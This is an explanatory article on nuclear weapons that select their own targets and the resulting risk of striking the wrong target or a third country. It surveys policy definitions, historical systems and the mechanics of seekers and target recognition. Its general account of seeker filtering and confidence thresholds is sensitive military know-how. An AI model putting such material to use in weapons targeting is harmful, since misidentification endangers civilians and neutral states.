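# Nuclear weapons that choose their own targets, and the risk of hitting the wrong target or a third country

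## What does it mean for a nuclear weapon to choose its own target?

A nuclear weapon chooses its own target when people launch it without specifying the exact object or place it will strike, and its onboard software selects one after launch based on what its sensors detect. Ordinarily, planners pick a place, crews load its coordinates, and the missile flies there. The debate about automation in nuclear forces is mostly about early-warning computers and command systems, and only a small part of it concerns weapons that might choose targets in flight.

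Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) devoted three sentences of *A Stable Nuclear Future?* to nuclear delivery vehicles that could select their targets autonomously. They wrote that such a vehicle would introduce additional risks. Even if a person deliberately ordered the strike, hitting the wrong target, perhaps even in a third country, "could unintentionally escalate a conflict". They added that there was no evidence at the time that Status-6, the Russian nuclear-powered torpedo now better known as Poseidon, could select targets by itself.

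The three analysts made a conditional claim, with no mechanism, past case or estimate of likelihood. The important part of the claim is that a human gives the order. The standard safeguard in nuclear policy is a human in the loop, meaning that a stated action cannot happen unless a person approves it. If the stated action is the launch, the safeguard works exactly as intended in their scenario, because a person approves the launch, but the warhead still goes somewhere that nobody approved.

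### The vehicle, the platform and the order to launch

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform is the submarine, aircraft, missile launch facility or launcher truck that releases the weapon. A delivery vehicle is the missile, torpedo or bomb that carries the warhead to its target, and it is not expected to return. The difference matters because a platform can patrol and return. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that sending an uncrewed bomber on patrol is a much smaller step than firing a one-way missile or torpedo, since leaders still have time to think and perhaps to recall it. Operators can also abort some one-way weapons after launch. A delivery vehicle that could circle while it waited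 for permission to strike would make the distinction even less clear, because its launch would no longer mean that an attack was under way.

Deciding whether to launch is also separate from deciding what to hit, and a state could hand either decision to a machine while keeping the other. Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet system for ensuring retaliation after a surprise attack, concerns the decision to launch, not the choice of target. Conversely, a president could order a strike and leave a nuclear torpedo to choose which of several ships to hit.

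Software could also pick targets before launch. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, Hruby and Miller (2021) imagine a system that uses warning and sensor data to work out the best set of targets just before the missiles leave. This would delegate a serious decision to software, but a person could still, in principle, read the list and reject it, which is impossible once the vehicle itself makes the choice.

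### How people set nuclear targets

Governments guard their target lists closely, and the American procedure for choosing targets is the best documented. *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), describes four steps. The president issues broad guidance on adversaries, objectives and categories of target. The Secretary of Defense turns this into specific military objectives and constraints, including kinds of facility that planners must not target. The Joint Staff assigns forces and specifies when and why a commander should use each attack option. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then writes the war plan, a set of strike options against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Other nuclear states probably follow broadly similar principles, though the evidence for them is much thinner.

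Strategic Command keeps its identified targets in a database called the National Target Base. Planners match weapons to them in a step known as weaponeering, which takes account of how hard the target is, how much damage they want, how fast the enemy could rebuild and whether civilians live nearby. For each pairing they calculate a damage expectancy, the product of four probabilities:

damage expectancy = launch survival × arrival × system reliability × damage

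Planners estimate a weapon's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that it survives until launch, gets through to the target, functions, and then does the required harm. If each probability were 0.9 (an invented figure), the product would be about 0.66, and a planner who wanted better odds could assign a second weapon to the same target. Accuracy affects the last probability and is measured as the radius of the circle within which at least half the weapons should fall. The calculation leaves out the chance that the weapon goes after the wrong object, because a person has already chosen the target.

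Planners also decide what to spare. American guidance from 1974 called for withholding some attacks on the enemy's highest command, and on the sensors and communications its leaders would need to understand what was happening. The aim was to leave somebody in Moscow who could recognise that an attack was limited and order a halt. Kristensen and colleagues list overflight of other countries among the factors that shape target selection. These are political judgements, and a radar echo contains no information about them.

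The chosen coordinates then go into the missile's guidance system. Some states load open-ocean coordinates during peacetime so that a missile launched by mistake would land in the water. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russian missiles automatically revert to their wartime targets if they are launched without a flight plan, and that the United States could retarget its whole missile force in ten seconds. In such cases, software switches between targets that people have entered.

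An intercontinental ballistic missile receives no human input after launch. It navigates by inertial guidance, which tracks the missile's own accelerations, sometimes supplemented by star sightings. Boulanin and colleagues therefore observe that ballistic missiles already operate autonomously in practice, as do crewed bombers and submarines that have cut contact with headquarters. "Autonomous" here means only that nobody at headquarters is steering, regardless of who chose the target.

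### Four degrees of delegation

How much a state hands over depends on what the people giving the order have already settled. Four degrees cover the range.

1. Fixed coordinates. People enter a point and the weapon goes there. A ballistic missile with purely inertial guidance, aimed at an airfield, will strike the runway whether or not any aircraft remain on it.
2. Sensor correction towards a fixed aimpoint, the aimpoint being the exact spot where the weapon should detonate. A missile that sights a star in flight can work out how far it has drifted and steer back towards the same runway. The sensor alters the path and leaves the destination alone.
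3. Choice among objects of a set class inside an area that people designated. The Israeli Harpy, a non-nuclear drone, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters as early as the 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its operators decide on radars, and on a region to search. They do not decide on this radar.
4. Choice among several classes or areas over a long time. An uncrewed undersea craft with orders to roam an ocean for weeks, and to attack a warship, a naval base or an oil terminal as opportunity allowed, would be an example.

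From here on, "target selection" means degrees 3 and 4, where the weapon's software determines what gets hit instead of only steering, as it does at degrees 1 and 2. Real weapons do not always fit a single degree. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. That puts it at degree 3 at least, and at degree 4 if its software chooses among several kinds of target for long enough.

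A weapon can choose its target without anything like deliberation. Horowitz and colleagues generally use "autonomous" for older systems that follow if-then rules written by engineers, and they thought machine learning too immature for nuclear operations. A seeker, the sensor and software that detect a target and steer towards it, might follow a single rule, such as attacking the largest echo in a given square of sea. This is crude, but it is still target selection, because the person who gave the order could not have said beforehand which ship the weapon would hit.

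The hard boundary is between degrees 2 and 3, and US policy makes the most careful attempt to draw it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it must be a particular one, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, rather than a general class of targets or a model of tank or aircraft. If the operator orders an attack on any destroyer in the strait, the weapon is therefore selecting the target.

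Homing weapons that lock on after launch are a hard case for this rule. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous when operators use tactics that maximize the chance that only the intended targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. These tactics work only if the seeker finds what the operator expected. If another ship has sailed into view, the seeker has to tell it apart from the target, and while it does so the weapon is working at degree 3, whatever category its owner assigned it.

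Delay has a similar effect. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The order named a particular group, but by then the drones can only look for a type of vehicle. Any weapon with a long journey to a moving target has this problem, and twenty minutes is short for such a journey.

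The American wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

### Why a ballistic missile falls outside the definition

Hruby and Miller define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target without meaningful human control". They concluded in 2021 that no nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle existing at the time met this definition.

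A ballistic missile is the obvious challenge to that conclusion, since it has no contact with people after launch and corrects its own flight. They answer that it has a preselected, preprogrammed target and a predetermined course. The missile performs only the last of the three actions in the definition. People identified and selected the target before launch, so the loss of contact afterwards only removes their chance to change their minds. The missile falls at degree 1 or 2 of the four.

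The same paper sets a wider test for full autonomy, which would include the ability to change trajectory, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target automatically, loiter, or return home without human involvement. Only one of these, automatic target identification, concerns what the weapon will hit. A missile that dodged every interceptor on its way to fixed coordinates would still belong at degree 2 at most. This distinction is easy to miss when officials or journalists describe a new weapon as autonomous.

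### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation

Escalation means that a conflict widens or intensifies. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unplanned escalation, and a weapon working at degree 3 or 4 could cause any of them.

Accidental escalation occurs when a technical fault, human error or incomplete control over its forces leads a state to commit an escalatory act it did not intend. The 2019 argument fits this route most directly. For example, a government might order a strike on an aircraft carrier, but the weapon's seeker misidentifies a large merchant ship as the carrier and the weapon destroys the merchant ship instead.

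In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not know that the act crosses the other side's red line. Suppose a weapon is ordered to attack any submarine in a certain stretch of water, and it sinks one that turns out to carry part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The software followed its instructions correctly, but the people who defined the class of targets had not considered everything it included. A planner choosing one submarine at a time might have decided not to attack that one.

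In catalytic escalation, an outsider's action sets two other states against each other. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of a hacker who takes over one state's uncrewed launch platform and uses it to attack another state, which they thought less likely than a simple loss of control. They saw a similar danger in delivery vehicles that depend on outside communications. Cutting those links would remove some of the ways an outsider could interfere, but operators could no longer recall the weapon. An outsider could also try to deceive the sensors of a vehicle that selects its own target, even if it carries no radio.

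The outsider in catalytic escalation triggers the conflict, whereas the third country in the 2019 argument is drawn into the war because a warhead has landed on it. The third country is neither the attacker nor the intended target, and the warhead may have hit it without anyone interfering.

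## Why would a state want such a weapon, and have any been built before?

A state might want a nuclear weapon that selects its own target because the target moves, because nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch, or because its leaders fear that an enemy's first strike would destroy their means of retaliation. Only the first reason calls for a weapon that selects targets, while the other two mainly call for one that can navigate alone and get past defences. Cold War designers repeatedly faced the problem of hitting moving targets, and they often, but not always, solved it without giving a nuclear weapon a seeker.

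### Targets that move

Suppose a patrol aircraft fixes a ship's position exactly, and the ship can make 30 knots. After t hours the ship could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 30 × t nautical miles. The area of that circle grows with the square of the delay:

area = π × (30t)² ≈ 2,827 × t² square nautical miles

| Weapon's journey | Time | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Comparable country |
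|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile flight | 30 minutes | 15 | about 700 | Luxembourg |
| Cruise missile, 1,000 miles at 480 knots | 2 hours 5 minutes | 62.5 | about 12,300 | Switzerland |
| Long torpedo run | 41 hours | 1,230 | about 4.75 million | slightly smaller than Russia |

Horowitz and colleagues calculated the 41 hours as the time Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, would take to run from the Denmark Strait to New York at 70 knots. New York is a fixed target, but Vladimir Putin has also named aircraft carrier groups, which move, as targets for the weapon. The circle ignores coastlines, which would limit where a real ship could go. It also assumes the attacker knows the ship's position at launch, which is seldom true. If the sighting is an hour old when a ballistic missile is launched, the total delay is 90 minutes and the ship could be anywhere within about 6,400 square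 nautical miles, nine times the area in the table.

One remedy is to send the weapon updates on the ship's position in flight. The size of the circle then depends on the age of the last report, however long the flight. If that report is five minutes old when the weapon arrives, the ship can have moved at most 2.5 nautical miles, and the circle shrinks to about 20 square nautical miles.

A larger warhead, or several warheads, can also make up for not knowing exactly where the target is. *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives the example of SUBROC, a rocket that American submarines carried until 1988. It flew about 35 miles and dropped a nuclear depth bomb. In deep water, sound bends back towards the surface at about that distance, in a band some five miles wide. A crew could therefore hear an enemy submarine in the band without knowing exactly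 where it was. The 200-kiloton warhead had a lethal radius of around 2.5 miles, so it could kill a submarine anywhere across the band's width.

This approach soon becomes impractical. An earlier American depth bomb of 32 kilotons had a lethal radius of just over a mile, so six times the yield bought only about twice the radius. Covering the ballistic missile's circle would take at least 36 warheads of SUBROC's size, even if their lethal areas fitted together without overlapping. The cruise missile's circle would take about 625, and the torpedo's about 240,000. (The lethal radius is for submarines, so the numbers for surface ships would differ, but not by enough to rescue the method.)

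The remaining remedy is a seeker that searches the area when the weapon arrives. It is attractive because it needs neither a radio link nor a huge warhead. But a longer delay means a larger circle to search, with more other vessels in it. If merchant ships were spread evenly across the sea, doubling the delay would quadruple the number of wrong ships the seeker might find.

Most nuclear deterrence does not require a weapon that can search for its target, because cities and missile silos do not move. Horowitz and colleagues list the most important inland targets in a nuclear war as leadership bunkers, command centres, strategic forces, critical infrastructure and population centres. Nearly all of these are in fixed locations. The main exceptions on land are truck-mounted missile launchers. An enemy's ability to retaliate depends largely on how hard its launchers and submarines are to find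 and track, so a nuclear weapon that could search for them would appeal most to a state hoping to disarm its enemy. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate has less need for one, because it can aim at cities.

Horowitz and colleagues thought that Poseidon would add only slightly to Russia's options against land targets, but that Moscow might see more value in it for limited nuclear strikes on ships. A government could hope that a nuclear explosion far from land would frighten its enemy into stopping without destroying a city, and this would give it a reason to want a weapon that can find an aircraft carrier.

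### Communications that fail

In-flight updates need a working link. An enemy can jam a radio signal or destroy the satellite that relays it, and radio travels badly through seawater. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, an edited volume from the same Stockholm institute as the 2020 study, observes that people cannot operate underwater systems remotely. Boulanin therefore treats the autonomy of Poseidon, a long-range torpedo, as mainly a requirement of travelling underwater.

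A weapon that loses contact with its operators doesn't necessarily need to choose its own target, as ballistic missiles show. Boulanin expects machine learning to help delivery vehicles navigate more precisely and resist jamming, and notes that several countries are exploring its use to control hypersonic vehicles, which fly too fast for manual operation. These uses concern how a vehicle reaches its target, which people can still set before launch.

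If the target has moved and the link has gone, the weapon can strike the ship's last known position, abandon the attack, or search for the ship. Its owners have to choose which it will do before launch, when they cannot know what else will be in the area. With a conventional torpedo, they can accept that a search will sometimes find the wrong target. The same mistake with a nuclear warhead would be much more serious, but a state that believes it will get only one shot would lose it by abandoning the attack.

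### Fear of losing the second strike

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the states most likely to accept risky automation are those least sure of their second strike, the ability to retaliate with forces that survive an attack. A state that feels secure has little to gain from new automation and gives more weight to the possibility of an accident, while one that expects to lose its command posts or missiles in the first hour may prefer a riskier system to none. The steps they say such a state might take are automated early warning, longer-endurance uncrewed platforms, more automatic launch procedures, and the automation of "new aspects of target selection for nuclear delivery vehicles". They describe a general tendency and do not predict that any insecure state would take every step.

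The Soviet Union fits this tendency, since it worried more than the United States about being able to retaliate and automated more, although the two countries had similar means. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could destroy most of their forces and that planned missile defences would stop the rest. Their semi-automated retaliation system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders if other links failed, but according to a chapter in Boulanin's edited volume, it never built them into a comparable system, because it feared an accident.

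Perimeter is a precedent for accepting risk, but not for letting a weapon select targets. Retaliation doesn't usually need a weapon that selects its own target either. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a torpedo that could evade anti-submarine forces might reassure Russian leaders, since American missile defences could not stop it. They thought the reassurance would be limited because torpedoes cannot reach inland targets, although it could be greater for a country whose enemy kept its most important targets on the coast. In both cases the benefit comes from getting past the defences, which the torpedo could do while heading for a harbour that people had chosen years earlier.

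Military habit also discourages states from building such weapons. Boulanin describes the nuclear field as well known for its conservatism and slow to adopt new information technology, for fear of adding vulnerabilities or losing reliability. The American command system was still using eight-inch floppy disks in 2016. An insecure state might overcome that reluctance, but it would probably start with automation that protected its forces or communications, because it fears losing them.

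### American weapons: wires, warheads and seekers

The Mark 45 torpedo, also called ASTOR, was a nuclear weapon the US Navy developed for use against fast submarines. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, an official technical history, dates its service to roughly 1958–1976. The data sheet lists a nuclear warhead, guidance by gyroscope and wire, and no homing. The crew of the launching submarine steered the torpedo through the wire and also used the wire to detonate it, since it had no contact or proximity fuze. Naval Gazing attributes this arrangement to the requirement for positive control, the rule that a nuclear weapon must do nothing without a deliberate human command. If the wire broke, the crew could no longer detonate the torpedo.

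The engineering history suggests that the Navy left a seeker out of ASTOR for technical reasons, not to keep people in charge. Homing torpedoes had existed since the Second World War, but they were slow. The air-dropped Mark 24, which followed the sound of a submarine, made 12 knots. In the late 1950s nobody could build a torpedo that homed at ASTOR's speed of about 40 knots. Steering by wire could bring a fast torpedo fairly near a submarine, but not near enough for an ordinary explosive to work. A 1956 Navy study, Project Nobska, proposed a nuclear warhead to cover the remaining distance, and ASTOR carried one of 11 kilotons. At 40 knots, the later model took 15 minutes to reach its full range of 10 miles, and in that time a 30-knot submarine could travel 7.5 miles.

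So the Mark 45 combined two of the remedies, updates and a larger warhead, but not the third. It ranks at the bottom of the four degrees of delegation, arguably below degree 1, because people could still change its course or choose not to detonate it after launch. SUBROC and the Navy's nuclear depth bombs belong at degree 1 because they went to a place and exploded at a set depth or time, or on hitting the seabed.

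Its successor, the conventional Mark 48, also trails a wire but, unlike the Mark 45, can home on targets. If the wire is cut, it switches to "fully autonomous homing", according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025). The same fault would have prevented a Mark 45 from receiving the order to explode. Naval Gazing reports occasional later proposals for nuclear warheads that crews could insert into existing Mark 48s. If the Navy had adopted one without changing the torpedo's guidance, it would have had a nuclear weapon that operated at degree 3 whenever its wire broke.

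American air defence had already combined nuclear warheads with seekers. Bomarc, an unpiloted interceptor that the US Air Force kept in service from 1959 to 1972 and Canada also deployed, could fly hundreds of miles to meet incoming bombers. Controllers on the ground assigned it to an aircraft they saw on radar, and computers steered it there by radio. A radar in its nose took over for the last few miles. With one bomber in the seeker's view, this is closest to degree 2, because the aimpoint moves with the aircraft but a person has already chosen the target and the sensor only steers. With several aircraft close together, the seeker might have had to pick one, which would be degree 3. The warhead's yield of several kilotons made the choice within a tight formation less important, but a mistaken attack on an airliner would have been just as serious.

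The nuclear Falcon, a small air-to-air missile that American interceptors carried from the early 1960s, left less of the targeting to the weapon. The interceptor's radar shone on the bomber, and the missile followed the reflections. Because the crew had to keep indicating the target until the end of the flight, the missile stays at degree 2. Its warhead was equal to about 250 tons of TNT, so a near miss could still destroy the bomber. The Genie, an older American air-to-air weapon, left even less to the weapon, since it was an unguided rocket with a nuclear warhead.

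### Soviet missiles against aircraft carriers

The Soviet Navy expected to fight American carrier groups from long range and wanted the option of using nuclear warheads. Tu-22M bombers carried the Kh-22, a large missile. Air Power Australia, a defence analysis site, places the bomber and missile at the "sharp end" of Soviet naval and tactical nuclear strike forces. The KSR-5, a smaller relative of the Kh-22, had three similar kinds of guidance: inertial navigation, an active radar seeker that sends out its own signal, and a seeker that homes on enemy radars.

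The Kh-22's degree depends on the version and on how the crew used it. A nuclear round flying to set coordinates on inertial guidance alone would be at degree 1. In the usual account of the anti-ship version, the bomber's crew locked the missile's radar on to a ship before release, which puts it at degree 2 for as long as the lock held. From far away, a ship is only an echo on a radar screen, and the crew could select an echo without knowing whether it came from a carrier or a tanker. Even a degree 2 weapon could therefore hit the wrong ship because the crew had selected it by mistake.

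The P-700 Granit, which NATO calls Shipwreck, is the hardest case. It entered service in 1983 on submarines and large surface ships. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, gives it a range of 625 kilometres, inertial guidance with active radar homing, and either a high-explosive or a nuclear warhead. The missile flew most of the way on inertial guidance and began to search for a target near the end. At an assumed average of 1,000 knots, a flight to its full range would take about 20 minutes. A ship at 30 knots could travel 10 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 320 square nautical miles.

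According to Russian accounts, retold in The War Zone's *Watch Russia's Only Operational Battlecruiser Launch a Massive Shipwreck Anti-Ship Missile*, one missile in a Granit salvo climbs to search with its radar while the rest stay low. It classifies the ships it detects and assigns them as targets to the missiles below. If defenders shoot it down, another missile takes its place. If these accounts are right, nuclear-capable missiles were able to divide a fleet's ships among themselves in the early 1980s.

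CMANO-DB, a database for a naval war game, gives a less dramatic account, in which the high missile sends its radar picture back to the command platform "for further target designation". In that version, people on the launching ship could decide which missile went where. CMANO-DB draws on Wikipedia, so it is not strong enough evidence to reject the other account, and Granit has no known record of combat against ships that might show which is right. Its radar homing and optional nuclear warhead are well documented, but the sharing out of targets is still an unconfirmed claim.

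Granit's place on the four degrees does not depend on that claim. A carrier travels with escorts. If a missile turns on its radar near the group and has to pick one echo from several, it is choosing among objects of a class inside an area that people designated, which is degree 3. If the salvo did divide its targets, the missiles made the same kind of choice in a more elaborate way. If the ship's crew assigned the targets from the radar picture, Granit could be degree 2, but only if each missile then found the ship the crew had meant.

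The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance lists a single guidance system for both warheads, which suggests that nuclear rounds also homed by radar. Soviet crews may not have used them that way, however, because a commander with a warhead of several hundred kilotons might have been content to aim at the middle of the formation.

### The two Tomahawks

The American Tomahawk cruise missile is a clearer comparison, because the Navy built both nuclear and anti-ship versions in the 1980s. The nuclear version attacked land targets at coordinates that planners had chosen. It measured the height of the ground beneath it and compared the measurements with a stored map to correct its course. It belongs at degree 2, because a sensor corrected its path while the aimpoint stayed fixed. The anti-ship version carried a conventional warhead and a radar seeker. It belongs at degree 3, because it flew to the area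 where the enemy ship was expected to be and could then fly a search pattern until it found something.

The Navy had thus put the seeker on a conventional missile and not on the nuclear one. This could reflect a rule against nuclear weapons that look for their own targets, but the targets themselves explain it just as well. An airfield stays where it is, whereas a destroyer doing 30 knots could move more than 15 nautical miles during the half-hour that a Tomahawk took to fly 250. Bomarc is also evidence against a firm American rule, since the Air Force had accepted a nuclear warhead and a radar seeker in the same missile two decades earlier.

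### Whether an autonomous nuclear weapon has existed

Hruby and Miller concluded in 2021 that no existing nuclear weapon could identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. Bomarc had been out of service for almost fifty years by then, so their conclusion doesn't cover it. Russia still had Granit, and whether Granit contradicts the conclusion depends on what counts as meaningful control.

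How autonomous a Granit is depends on the circumstances of the launch as well as on the missile's design. A captain might fire Granits at a carrier group in open ocean, 20 minutes' flight away, while a reconnaissance aircraft watches the group. The captain has chosen the enemy, the group and the moment, and can reasonably expect the missiles to find nothing else. The US Department of Defense's directive would probably class this shot as semi-autonomous. On the four degrees it is still degree 3, because nobody could say beforehand which ship each missile would hit. If the captain fires the same missiles into a busy shipping lane on an hour-old sighting, the seekers may find ships that nobody selected, and the shot would be hard to call semi-autonomous even under the directive's wording.

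This history is therefore consistent with Hruby and Miller's conclusion if choosing a group of ships counts as choosing the target. But it contradicts the broader belief that nobody has ever put a nuclear warhead on a missile whose seeker picks among objects. Petr Topychkanov makes a similar claim in a chapter of Boulanin's volume, writing that autonomy in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces "has never replaced the human in the loop". That is true of Granit if the loop ends at launch, because people gave the order to fire.

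Hruby and Miller also judged fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky, partly because current software struggled to identify objects reliably. Granit's designers had accepted a much older seeker nearly forty years before, but the missile's short flight and small search area limited the danger. None of these Cold War weapons operated at degree 4, which involves roaming for days among several kinds of target. A torpedo that had to find a carrier after a 41-hour run would have to search a circle about 15,000 times as large as Granit's.

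## How does a missile or torpedo find a target without a person?

A missile or torpedo that finds its own target travels to an area people have chosen, switches on its seeker, and compares whatever it detects with a description stored before launch. It then steers towards the object that fits best. Every long-range guided weapon needs navigation to reach its target area, and this step involves no choice of target. The weapon selects its target near the end of the journey, when several objects may fit the description or the intended one may have gone.

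### Navigation

Riedel, Hall and colleagues divide steering a weapon into three tasks in *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* (2010). Navigation is finding where the weapon is, guidance is determining how to get from there to the aimpoint, and control is making the weapon follow that course. For a target that stays still, the aimpoint is already set before any of these tasks begins.

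An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and measures every acceleration and rotation. Adding up the accelerations gives the speed and direction of travel, and adding those up gives the position. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimate drifts, and a long flight needs an outside reference to correct it.

Over land, a missile can correct its position by terrain matching, as the nuclear Tomahawk did. It compares the height of the ground below with a stored map. Flat or repetitive ground would match in too many places, so planners pick rough, distinctive stretches in advance. In the system that Riedel and colleagues describe, the missile takes several fixes and corrects its position only if at least two agree.

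Scene matching uses pictures of the ground instead of heights. The computer reduces each picture from the missile's camera to black and white points, lays it over every possible position on a stored image, and counts the points that match. It takes the position with the highest count as the missile's location. Shadows, seasons and new buildings can make a wrong position score higher than the right one, so the early Tomahawk cruise missile compared three pictures in a row and checked that at least two of the results fitted its known speed.

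Scene matching, like target recognition, compares a picture with a stored one. But the stored picture shows a place that planners chose, and the missile uses the result only to correct its estimate of its own position. The missile therefore works at degree 2. A false match can bring the warhead down in the wrong place, which could be a disaster if the warhead is nuclear. A recognition error differs in that it directs the weapon at the wrong object, which could be anywhere in the area the seeker searches.

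Inertial guidance suits a target at known coordinates. But a target that manoeuvres, or whose location is uncertain at launch, requires a sensor on the weapon, as *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of homing missiles, explains. When the US Navy began planning an anti-ship role for its land-attack Tomahawk in 2017, it could keep the existing warhead but needed a new homing sensor, called a seeker, according to *Tactical Tomahawk Missile and Weapon System*, a report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E).

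### How an anti-ship missile picks a ship

*Smart Weapons*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the Harpoon, a conventional American missile, follows the basic sequence. It flies to the target's location, turns on its seeker, finds the target and strikes "without further action from the firing platform". Until the seeker comes on, the missile follows a preset path and cannot react to anything.

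Harpoon has an active seeker, which sends out its own radar signal. A passive seeker only receives signals, such as a ship's heat or radio emissions. A semi-active seeker, like the one on the nuclear Falcon, follows the reflections of a beam sent from elsewhere, so whoever points the beam largely chooses the target. Active and passive seekers can select a target without a person.

Limits on power and weight usually confine active homing to the last part of the flight. If the seeker turns on early, it can search a wide area and is more likely to find a target that has moved, but it will also detect more of the other ships nearby. If it turns on late, it detects fewer ships but may miss the target.

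Once switched on, the radar receives echoes from waves, rain, coastline and ships. The software treats an echo that stands out from its surroundings as an object, and estimates the object's direction, distance and perhaps speed. It then applies rules to discard objects, which might exclude anything outside the designated area, anything too small to be a warship, or anything so large that it must be an island.

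A missile can also use radar signals to distinguish its target from other ships. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* explains that an anti-ship Tomahawk that attacked the first ship it detected had a good chance of hitting the wrong one. Its designers therefore added a receiver to detect radar emissions typical of the intended target. This helped only if the target had its radar on. In one simulation from the 1980s, eight of 139 anti-ship Tomahawks hit neutral ships.

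If several objects pass the filters, the software ranks them. Ranking by echo size may select a tanker, while ranking by distance from the expected position may select the destroyer beside it. People influence which ship the missile hits only through a rule they set before launch, without having seen the ships.

The seeker then locks on to the top-ranked object. A common steering method turns the missile in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Sailors use the same test to spot a collision course. The method works the same way whether the target is a destroyer or a ferry. *Homing Guidance*, a textbook chapter (Kabamba and Girard, 2014), defines the purpose of this last stage as hitting, or coming close to, "a preselected target".

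Jamming, a decoy or heavy rain can break a missile's lock on its target. The missile may continue towards the target's predicted position for a while, then search again and filter and rank whatever is now in view. A missile that first locked on to the right ship can therefore end up attacking another.

Some newer weapons look for a particular ship. According to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, uses several kinds of sensor to find a specific target within a group of ships. Even if an operator has chosen the target, the missile's seeker has to tell it apart from the ships around it, which is harder than finding any large vessel.

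### How a torpedo searches

Radar does not work underwater, so most homing torpedoes use sound. A torpedo typically runs to a chosen point and then weaves or circles while it searches. It can listen for propellers and machinery, or send out sound pulses and listen for echoes. Some torpedoes begin by listening and switch to pulses once they find something.

A torpedo's software has to ignore echoes from the seabed and the surface. Depth limits can exclude some objects, and an echo from a moving vessel returns at a slightly different pitch, which helps the software separate it from the background. If the torpedo loses its target, it can circle and search again until it runs out of fuel.

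FAS's course notes, *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, describe homing as a reaction to "some distinguishing characteristic of the target". A torpedo can detect fewer such characteristics than a missile that can form a radar or infrared image. A noisy merchant ship may be easier to hear than a quiet warship. Differences in water temperature also bend sound, which can hide a vessel or make it seem to be somewhere else.

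### Automatic target recognition

Size, position and signal strength are crude clues to an object's identity. Automatic target recognition adds software that assigns each object to a class, such as "warship" or "merchant ship".

The older method dates from the 1970s. Engineers store a library of target signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine, and the software checks whether a detected object matches one. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), such software could generally recognise only large, well-defined military objects and could not learn new signatures after deployment. SIPRI counted at least 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, 130 of them armed. About a third used it only to advise human operators. Another third, mainly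 defences against incoming projectiles, could attack without an operator's direct involvement.

A neural network replaces the hand-written signatures. Engineers give it thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. SIPRI found in 2017 that machine learning for target recognition was still limited to experimental research. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since put neural networks on attack drones.

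A network of this kind usually gives each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. A network trained only on cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats will therefore assign a hospital ship to one of those three classes, perhaps with a high score. The score often overstates the chance that the network is right, though it may look like a probability.

Designers can set a confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the weapon may attack. The invented scores below are for the class "warship":

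| Object in view | Score in calm weather | Score in heavy seas |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Large tanker | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fishing boat | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the weapon attacks the carrier in calm weather and nothing in heavy seas. With a threshold of 0.65, it attacks the carrier in calm weather but the tanker in heavy seas. No threshold would make it attack the carrier in both, because the tanker has the higher score in heavy seas. Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but increases attacks on the wrong ones, and reducing both requires better recognition.

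A commander who expects only one shot has a reason to set the threshold low, while a neutral country with ships nearby would want it as high as possible but has no say in setting it.

### Why recognition fails

AI systems can fail abruptly in situations their makers did not anticipate, which Hruby and Miller describe as brittle failure. A system of hand-written rules fails when no rule covers the situation, and a trained network fails when its training data contained nothing similar. The network still produces a score, so it may give no sign of trouble.

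Some objects are hard to tell apart even in good conditions. The largest container ships are about 400 metres long, longer than any aircraft carrier, so a rule based on size cannot separate them. A long ship may look short when seen from the bow. Navies also operate supply ships built to merchant designs, which may closely resemble civilian vessels.

Waves, rain, islands and harbour cranes can hide a target or produce echoes that look like one. SIPRI reports that false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered. Ships are therefore harder to pick out near a coast than in open ocean.

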